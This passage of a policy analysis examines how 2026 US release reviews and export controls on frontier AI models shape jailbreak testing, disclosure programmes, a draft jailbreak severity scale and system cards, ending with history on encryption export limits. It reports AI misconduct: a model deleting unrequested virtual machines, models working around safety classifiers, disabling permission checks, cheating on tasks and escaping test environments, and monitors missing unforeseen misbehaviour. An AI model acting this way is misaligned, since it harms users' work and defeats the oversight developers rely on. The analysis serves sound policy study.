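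The model also treats p as fixed, although there is always another flaw to find. In June 2026, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's security newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* If officials restrict an AI model for any flaw at all, its developer risks restriction for as long as it keeps looking.

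### What developers and partners could learn from June

Anthropic lost its models under the June order because Amazon found a flaw that Anthropic's own testing had missed. That gives developers a reason to search harder, so that they find such flaws before their partners do.

That lesson depends on what happens to a developer that reports a flaw itself, and the evidence on this conflicts. Anthropic disclosed UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak on launch day, and officials left the model on sale for another three days. This suggests that disclosing a weakness doesn't always lead to a restriction, though three days is a short time. The two accounts of the June order also imply different values of s. If the unnamed official was right to blame Anthropic's response, s is low for a developer that reacts quickly, but if Anthropic was right, s is high even for minor flaws.

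The chance that outsiders find a flaw varies greatly between companies. FAR.AI, a non-profit organisation that tests safeguards, measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Less than a week later, however, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got Sol to help with cyberattacks. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

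A developer whose safeguards can be broken for a few hundred dollars should assume that somebody will break them. The remaining flaws in a well-guarded AI system are harder to find, so others are less likely to notice them. If the model above is roughly right, harsh restrictions discourage testing most at the companies with the best safeguards.

Outside discovery also matters only if the people who find flaws tell someone. Amazon's cloud service sells access to Fable, so Amazon's customers lost the model too. Katie Moussouris thought the government had reacted far more strongly than the Amazon report justified, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A researcher at another partner company might decide it is safer to phone the developer and write nothing down. If many partners did this, officials would hear about fewer flaws, and developers would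 have less reason to find them first. In the model, q could fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and a developer that expected a certain restriction would stop testing.

Amazon itself kept cooperating, helping Anthropic and the government review the evidence and then joining the work on a common scale for jailbreaks. This is some evidence against a general retreat from searching for flaws, but Amazon is a large company with a commercial interest in getting Fable back on sale. A small security firm has less to gain from staying involved and would be less able to withstand a dispute with the government.

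### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no common scale for judging how serious the Amazon finding was. When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it said that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. A shared scale could make it less risky to report a minor flaw, if officials used it. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with its Glasswing partners.

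The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models can do the same | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
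| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work turns the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

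If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, assessors rate it CJS-0 and stop there. Otherwise, the total score gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower, for example because the model revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software or because the developer has no quick way to block the technique. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the examples published with the draft. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and an SQL injection (a common attack on databases) taken from ordinary tutorials rates CJS-0.

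Assessors measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today is rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it.

The Amazon finding can be rated the same way. If weaker models could do everything in the report, as Anthropic says, the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. But if Fox Business was right that the workaround unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, capability gain and breadth would be high, and the rating could reach the top levels. The two sides could have used the scale to identify what they disagreed about, but someone would still have had to test how much more the technique could unlock.

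The draft also gives a jailbreak a lower total score if its finder keeps it confidential. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but it gives developers another reason to prefer researchers who agree to keep their findings confidential. Because the baseline includes other public models, a capable model with poor safeguards could also lower the rating of flaws in other developers' products.

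### The objection that developers grade themselves

A company that has to report severe jailbreaks has an incentive to rate its own as mild. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies being assessed will have the same credibility problem as one run by software vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers already grade reports against rubrics that are often unpublished, and that a finding one company puts in its top category might barely interest another. They support the draft scale but want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company's leaders would have to sign off on any decision to overrule the expert, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

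The rule against lowering a rating is only a partial safeguard. Executives cannot reduce the total after assessors have added it up, but the company's own staff choose the four scores. Capability gain is the easiest score to dispute, because a low score there can end the assessment.

Software security shows the risk of giving such scores legal force. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its proposal, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US federal agencies used those scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. Resilient Cyber reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has now replaced them with a method that accounts for such circumstances. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, since the same technique is far more dangerous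 in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. If officials restricted every model with a CJS-3 flaw, they would repeat the mistake of basing rules on a score without considering how the affected system is used.

Resilient Cyber would prefer a scale run by OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. This recommendation isn't neutral, because the article's author is a founding member of that project. Other founding members come from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so an OWASP scale would give developers less control but would not exclude them.

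So far, the work has moved towards industry bodies. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that on 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites unnamed people who say the three companies plan a standards body without government oversight, possibly by the end of the year. Shared ownership would help in one way, because each company has good reason to object if a rival rates its own flaws too leniently. But all of them would benefit from a scale that rates few flaws as serious enough to justify government action.

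### Bug bounties and confidentiality agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave call Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks much more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report a jailbreak to other developers whose models it affects.

Anthropic's arrangements for other dangers are much more closed. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts researchers by application and requires a non-disclosure agreement. The program's terms prohibit participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and OpenAI's equivalent terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the others.

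Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic had a strong incentive after the June order to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks properly. That pressure probably explains the timing, because Anthropic opened the channel on the day Commerce lifted the order. The channel is also some of the best evidence that a restriction can improve testing, because it made flaws easier for outsiders to report.

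The new programme pays nothing, however. In an earlier bounty, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. The company has argued that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. It has also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, which will not reassure a researcher who fears another ban.

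Other developers have done less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, where they have such programmes. Google argues that these problems need long-term work across several disciplines and directs people to feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that they could report a particular bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated response. The email included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

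### Legal risk and safe harbours for researchers

Probing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy. A researcher who does it without permission can lose their account and may worry about a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who test or report in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue over good-faith safety research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for doing it (a technical safe harbour).

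Several companies already invited researchers to apply for early access or gave them free computing credits. The proposal describes these schemes as useful, but they let the company decide who may look for flaws. A safe harbour would also protect people the company had not chosen. The Hacking Policy Council had asked governments in 2023 to clarify and extend legal protection for independent AI red-teaming.

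The problem was still unsolved in 2026. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, again asked policymakers and developers to introduce safe harbours. Their proposal would protect good-faith researchers and auditors only if auditors follow established best practices, and they want to avoid creating a gap in liability. These conditions would make a safe harbour easier for companies to accept but harder for an amateur with an effective jailbreak to use. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned that existing protections may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security channels.

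In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. No single vendor can suppress a finding that goes through CERT/CC. FLARE-AI is at an early stage and depends on AI developers choosing to respond.

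A company's promise also binds only the company. Anthropic can agree not to sue a researcher, but it can't stop the Commerce Department from treating it as an export when the researcher shows a controlled answer to a foreign co-author. It also can't promise that officials will leave the model on the market after they read the report. The 2024 proposal mainly aimed to protect researchers from developers, but since June researchers also have to consider government action.

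### Evidence of narrowed or concealed testing

Direct evidence that restrictions reduce testing would be a company dropping a test or omitting a finding from a system card because of them, or an employee's account of either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave document ignored reports and broad confidentiality agreements, which are related but different problems. The June order cannot have caused xAI's silence, which began eight months earlier.

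Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this behaviour. In 2024, legal scholars warned that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A developer with that fear has a reason to keep poor records whether or not it needs permission to release a model. If a developer stopped writing down its findings after June, it would be hard to tell whether it was worried about lawsuits or about being refused permission.

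Some disclosures since the order are evidence against general concealment. In July, OpenAI published METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on software tasks. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that its models had reached real systems during tests that summer. Neither disclosure is strong evidence that developers would be candid when a finding could lead to a restriction. The cheating fell outside the cyber capabilities that the executive order covers, and other people already knew about some of Anthropic's incidents and could have disclosed them first.

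Outside grades give a broader picture but little evidence about cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of its models' ability to do research autonomously and of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. It also judges that companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The index came out in July, too soon after the order to show whether any company had changed how hard it looked for flaws.

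Published documents may never show whether developers search less for flaws that could block a release. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. Public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. Companies also write their own system cards and securities filings, and neither would readily show that a company had not run a particular test.

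An auditor could learn more by comparing a company's test plans, staff hours and unpublished findings from before and after June 2026, and by interviewing the people who did the work. Brundage and colleagues propose audits with that kind of access and define four levels of assurance for them. They consider the highest level, the only one at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, not yet feasible.

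## How waiting periods and official test criteria change what is evaluated

Release restrictions can change testing even when a company searches for flaws as hard as before. A waiting period affects how much time testers have and which version of the model they see, and an official criterion shifts testing effort towards the danger it measures. The best-documented effect in 2026 is on how developers release models. There is much less evidence that developers have cut their own tests, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's published testing has not narrowed to cybersecurity.

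### Fixed windows and uncertain waits

A fixed review window can give evaluators more time. UK AISI was still working on its jailbreak of Fable 5 when Anthropic released the model, and with another 30 days its red-teamers might well have found out whether they could make the jailbreak universal. A developer that knows the length of the window can also book testers and computing power in advance.

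The extra days help some tests more than others. Red-teamers improve an attack by repeating it, so they can use almost any amount of time. New capability tests take longer to prepare. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluator METR, found that public models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. A single attempt at a 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days, and evaluators need human attempts to know how hard the task is. A month is enough to run tests like these but leaves little time to write them.

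The executive order also affects who gets time to test, because it gives the government the model before other trusted partners. If officials count independent evaluators as partners, those evaluators might not start until the government has finished, and a developer in a hurry could leave them less time than they had before.

Developers can plan for the government's early access, which the order limits to 30 days, but not for the wait to learn whether a model is covered, because the order sets no deadline for that decision. A client note from the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, points out that because the benchmarking process is classified, developers should expect to have to ask the government whether their models qualify.

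Suppose a developer finishes a model ten weeks before it expects a rival to launch. If a 30-day official review must follow the developer's own tests, the developer has about 40 days for those tests. If the review could take two to eight weeks, the developer must either finish testing in two weeks or risk launching after the rival. The pressure is lower when the review and the developer's tests can run at the same time, but officials must then agree to review a model that the developer may still be changing.

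### How developers can respond to a wait

The most worrying way a developer could respond to a delay is by cutting its own tests. The argument that developers do this rests on their incentives rather than a documented example, and OpenAI's conduct in June suggests otherwise. OpenAI had done most of its safeguard testing before the limited preview of GPT-5.6 began, and it promised to continue testing during the preview. But the request for a preview came late, when there was little testing left to cut, so this case doesn't show what a developer would do if it expected a wait from the start of a project.

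A developer could also submit an earlier version of the model, so that the review runs while training continues. Outside evaluators already test early versions. According to OpenAI, SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risk, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safety restrictions. This is not evidence that developers submit early versions in response to government delay.

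At the August briefing on the framework, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, people familiar with the discussions told Axios. Testing a late version makes the results more reliable, because further training can change both what a model can do and how readily it refuses. But it also makes the developer wait when delay is most expensive, with a finished product and the least time to retrain it. Early versions suit capability tests, because the results can still influence training, while tests of safeguards need a version close to the final product.

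OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to different groups and compares the results. The request suggests that the companies thought a review could interrupt ordinary development work.

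Staged release is the only response with a documented government cause, because OpenAI limited its preview at the government's request. Anthropic released in stages for its own reasons before the order existed, so it would be wrong to count every staged release as an effect of regulation. It limited its first Mythos model to a small group because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, then released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

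A limited release delays the evidence that comes only from wide use, although developers can now estimate some of it beforehand. Before launching Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write the final reply in each, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. To check the method, OpenAI compared simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Developers therefore lose less information from a few weeks' delay than they once would have. But replaying old conversations reveals little about uses people have not yet tried or attackers who adapt to the new model.

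### The delays in proportion

Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The last column of the table uses that trend to estimate how much longer the tasks the newest models can complete would become during each 2026 delay, while the model that is waiting stays the same.

| Delay | Days | Share of one doubling period | Growth in task length |
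|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 13 | 12% | 9% |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | 19 | 17% | 13% |
| Longest review under the order | 30 | 27% | 21% |
| Review that officials first planned | 90 | 82% | 76% |

None of the actual delays was close to a full doubling time. The 90-day review would have been much more serious, because most of a doubling could have occurred by the time a model completed it.

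These percentages look more precise than they are. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) warns that the figure for any one model is rough. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A 21% change would fall well within that range. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

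Benchmarks may also overstate how much a month matters in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times what Google reported. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, a delayed model falls behind more slowly than the table implies.

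The interval between releases is a better guide to the commercial cost of a wait. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at intervals of 84 and 69 days. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April and made GPT-5.6 generally available 77 days later. A 30-day wait would take up 36% to 43% of those intervals. A developer that can't overlap the wait with other work would lose much of each model's time as its newest product, so it would have a stronger reason to save time elsewhere than the 3.6-month trend suggests.

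Developers' own testing periods are harder to establish because the most prominent figures in system cards measure effort, such as hours of chip time or numbers of bounty attempts. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so the company had at most three months to finish training the model and test it. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its preview. A 30-day review is therefore substantial compared with the developers' own schedules, and it could add a good deal of testing if the government has enough staff to use the time.

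### A threshold for cyber capability alone

The US threshold covers only cyber capability, so an unexpected result on a cyber test could delay a launch. A developer short of staff or computing power could reasonably prioritize those tests.

Specialists are scarce, so moving them to one task leaves fewer for others. Anthropic took people from other teams to expand its cyber safeguards staff before launching Fable 5, and a government threshold would encourage more such moves. The work those people left may have been less urgent or just less visible.

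Tests outside cybersecurity continued to produce important findings, but none of the following would make a model a covered frontier model under the order. OpenAI reported that SecureBio had concluded GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people with biological work, including laboratory experts who have little computing experience. In its own tests, OpenAI found that the model refused severe biological requests slightly less reliably than GPT-5.5 had. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected.

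A cyber threshold may still catch many models that are dangerous in other ways. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest, as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology. If the two abilities usually rise together, the threshold selects roughly the right models, but officials would still need to test them for more than hacking. Sources told Axios that the August framework defines a covered model by its state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks", without clearly defining either. That wording could include biological weapons, so officials might test for those too, but it could also leave developers less certain about what to test.

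### System cards before and after June 2026

If developers were narrowing their tests, their system cards might cover some subjects less or drop them. The table compares Anthropic's card for Fable 5 with its card for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) with its July card for GPT-5.6.

| Danger | Anthropic, June and September | OpenAI, April and July |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | In both cards | In both cards |
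| Biological and chemical weapons | In both cards | In both cards, with six new test tasks by July |
| Loss of control | Alignment risk rated in both cards | Larger set of tests for AI self-improvement from July |
| The model's own conduct | Full alignment assessment in both cards | Tests of deception and of coding agents in both cards, with three new monitoring tests in July |

The comparison provides no evidence that testing has narrowed. Most of OpenAI's additions were outside cybersecurity. One of its new self-improvement tests involves finding 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments, which each took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Anthropic's September card has a 14-page cyber section and a 49-page alignment assessment. Anthropic's card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, published on the day Commerce lifted the export controls, also covers alignment risk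 and automated AI research.

Google is only partly comparable. Naam took the figures on Google's internal work from the company's card for Gemini 4 Argon, so that card covers at least one subject besides cybersecurity. This does not show whether Google's testing changed after June.

Headings are a weak measure of how much testing was done, because a developer can keep a heading and do less work under it. The June card for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, while the last appendix of the September card for Fable 5.1 begins on page 210. The shorter card may reflect less testing, or only that Fable 5.1 was an update. The timing also makes before-and-after comparisons difficult, because Anthropic published the Fable 5 card a week after the executive order, and OpenAI had done much of the work in its July card before Commerce acted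 against Anthropic.

Anthropic's November card is a fairer test because the company prepared it after months under the new system. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card still includes biological threats, METR's capability tests and a long alignment section. It adds headings on escapes from test environments and on publishing harmful code to public software registries, which probably reflect that summer's incidents. It also has a section on testing by UK AISI, which suggests that the institute again had access before release.

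Other laws may help keep the tests broad. Anthropic describes its risk assessments across several categories as part of its compliance with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice, and it engages outside evaluators under the same framework. A developer that sells in those markets can't easily reduce its testing to the one danger in the American order. This protection is weaker for a model that only American organisations may use.

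### The exclusion of open-weight models

On 4 August 2026, the administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Axios reported that the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. But officials were considering adding open models to the framework later, according to sources in the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

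The exclusion lets a developer avoid the review by publishing its model's weights. A company that earns money from hosted access is unlikely to give the weights away to save 30 days. A company that already publishes weights, as Nvidia does, can keep doing so without waiting. The exclusion matters most to a developer undecided between open and closed release, because a closed release now brings a possible delay and government influence over its first users.

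Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. But Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear the framework will entrench closed models. Both effects are possible, because open developers avoid a delay, while closed developers get regular contact with officials and may be able to tell customers that the government has tested their product.

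The exclusion is hard to justify for safety evaluation, because testing before publication matters more for an open model than for a closed one. A developer can withdraw or repair a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles, and that treating them identically would create paperwork without providing equal protection. This is true after a model's weights are published, when officials have nobody to ask for a fix. Before publication, the developer controls an open-weight model as fully as a closed one, so the government could test both in the same way.

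Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary process "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models that worry officials most (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). American agencies can still test such models once the weights are public, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 in July. Independent researchers can too, so an open model may eventually get more outside testing than a closed one, although that testing comes too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

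### Use inside the company while release is blocked

A block on release doesn't stop a developer from using its own model. The June order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep working with them. Developers also use models heavily before release. OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6 Sol to speed up their development work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during pre-release testing, the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

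Internal use can cause harm without any release. OpenAI describes a case in which a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI found that Sol took actions of this severity more often than GPT-5.5, although the rate remained low. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored internally, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or launching other agents with permission checks disabled.

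The harm can also reach outsiders. In the July attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to a Hugging Face analysis reported by the Daily Signal.

Developers monitor internal use, but their monitors have weaknesses that outsiders might notice sooner. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.5 flagged 97.6% of known serious cases in a test on 21 real transcripts. OpenAI then removed each type of misbehaviour in turn from the monitor's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had foreseen. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, and staff mainly reviewed cases with that rating or higher. After a public release, customers and independent researchers may report behaviour that the monitor has underrated.

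Internal use also helps a developer build the next model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. If the newest model is responsible for much of that contribution, blocking its release does little to slow its developer, while the models available to the public and outside testers fall further behind those the company uses internally.

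The August framework may limit internal use of models during the 30-day review. According to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" in that period, and the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. It is unclear from the report whether "employees" means the developer's staff or the officials who review the model. If it means the developer's staff, the rule would reduce internal use, but it could also interrupt the company's own safety tests unless evaluators were exempt.

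Supporters of limited release can reply that it still prevents much of the risk. Criminals can't jailbreak a model without access to it, and a few vetted users are easier to monitor than millions of customers. Most of the internal accidents would happen under a wide release too, since developers keep using their models after they start selling them. Limited release also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tools.

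This is a good argument about misuse, but a much weaker one about a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because such a model has the widest access on the developer's own systems. The order's review does little about that danger, since it begins no more than 30 days before a planned release, when staff may already have been using the model for weeks.

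## What earlier export controls and approval rules did to testing

The record on AI developers covers only a few months, but governments have restricted encryption, hacking tools and medicines for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. American limits on encryption left weak settings in web software that attackers could still exploit 15 years after the rules changed. A control on hacking tools led HP to withdraw from a contest to find flaws in phones. Drug approval rules made rigorous trials routine, but the time those trials take appears to have discouraged companies from pursuing some treatments.

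### Weaker encryption for export

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s, the United States still classed most strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to export it. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that getting a licence took weeks or months and that the company had to name the final customer, which firms selling through resellers often could not do.

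In 1992, the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on a quicker export approval route for products with keys of no more than 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. A 56-bit key, the length in the government's civilian standard, was about 65,000 times harder to break. Products on the quicker route also had a 512-bit limit on the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key.

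The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes how the State Department tested encryption products before approving them for export. The department sent a company some data and a key, and the company returned the encrypted result. The product passed if the result matched the known answer. This confirmed that the product used the permitted algorithm correctly, but not that it protected anyone. The department kept the detailed conditions in its own document and could change them without asking for public comment.

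The limits applied only to exports, but they also weakened products inside the United States. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption and offered a weaker one online, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption and left American customers to replace that component themselves. About half of American technology companies' sales were abroad, and supporting two versions of a product cost much more than writing them. The National Research Council did not blame the controls alone, since few people anywhere used encryption and many had little interest in it.

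The government relaxed the limits in steps. In 1998 it eased controls on 56-bit products, and in September 1999 it announced that companies could export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Under the rules of January 2000, a company submitted a mass-market product once and could now ship it if it heard nothing for 30 days. Officials could still ask for more time, on grounds that Diffie and Landau thought were too vague.

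### FREAK and Logjam

The weak settings stayed in software after the rules ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on how to encrypt their traffic, using a protocol called TLS. Early versions of TLS included "export-grade" options with 512-bit keys to comply with the American limits. Programmers were supposed to stop using these options under a later version, but Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *A Messy State of the Union* (2017) that mainstream software still supported them. This seemed harmless because two modern programs should always choose the strongest option they share.

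In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that got round this choice. It required a position on the network between the user and the website, and worked in four steps:

1. The attacker intercepts the browser's opening message and asks the server for export-grade encryption instead.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
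4. The attacker breaks the key, then reads or alters the traffic.

Breaking a key took several hours, but servers usually kept the same key until somebody restarted them. Researchers spent about $100 to break the key for the National Security Agency's website, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). They could then insert content into the site, but they did not get into the agency's network.

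Later that year, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing keys, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Here the fault was in TLS itself. A server signed its part of the key without stating which option it had chosen, so an attacker could pass off an export-grade key as an ordinary one. Most of the work of breaking such a key depends on a large prime number that many servers share. After a week of calculation for one prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about 70 seconds. Two primes accounted for 92% of the vulnerable sites.

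The figures for FREAK come from internet-wide scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan.

| Attack | Share of the million most popular sites exposed | Share of all servers with browser-trusted certificates exposed | Work for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.6% | 36.7% | Several hours for each server's key |
| Logjam | 8.4% | 3.4% | One week for each shared prime, then about 70 seconds for each connection |

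Exposed servers had not necessarily been hacked, and FREAK also required a vulnerable browser. Many browsers had the bug, including versions of Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome. A week after the announcement, the sites still exposed included those of the US Senate and the University of Michigan itself.

Programmers kept adding export-grade settings after the limits ended. They added the most common of the weak primes to Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005, five years after key length stopped being a major factor in export decisions.

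Beurdouche and colleagues show why testers had missed such flaws. The TLS standard sets out the messages for each option separately and leaves programmers to combine the options in one program. Each additional option multiplies the combinations to check. The researchers sent several popular programs sequences of messages that no valid connection would contain. In 94 tests of each, they found 46 bugs in Java's server code and 6 in the server code of OpenSSL, which many websites use. Some of the bugs were years old.

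A developer that made a more restricted model for foreign users would have the same problem. It would need to test both versions and the system that decides which one a user gets, because attackers would try to fool that system. Giving everyone the restricted version would take less work, and many software companies did this in the 1990s. Anthropic did something similar in July 2026, when Fable 5 returned with its stricter classifier for users everywhere.

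Export-grade encryption stayed in use long after the rules that led to it had ended. This history is more relevant to open-weight models than to hosted ones, which a developer can repair for all its customers at once. In 2015, the operators of hundreds of thousands of servers each had to disable the encryption themselves. Many did so quickly, and Durumeric and colleagues soon found that the exposed share of servers with trusted certificates had fallen from 36.7% to 6.5%. Among the million most popular sites, though, it had fallen only from 9.6% to 8.5%. Old copies of published weights would also stay in use, so a weakness that a rule introduced in them could last much longer than the rule.

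### The control on intrusion software

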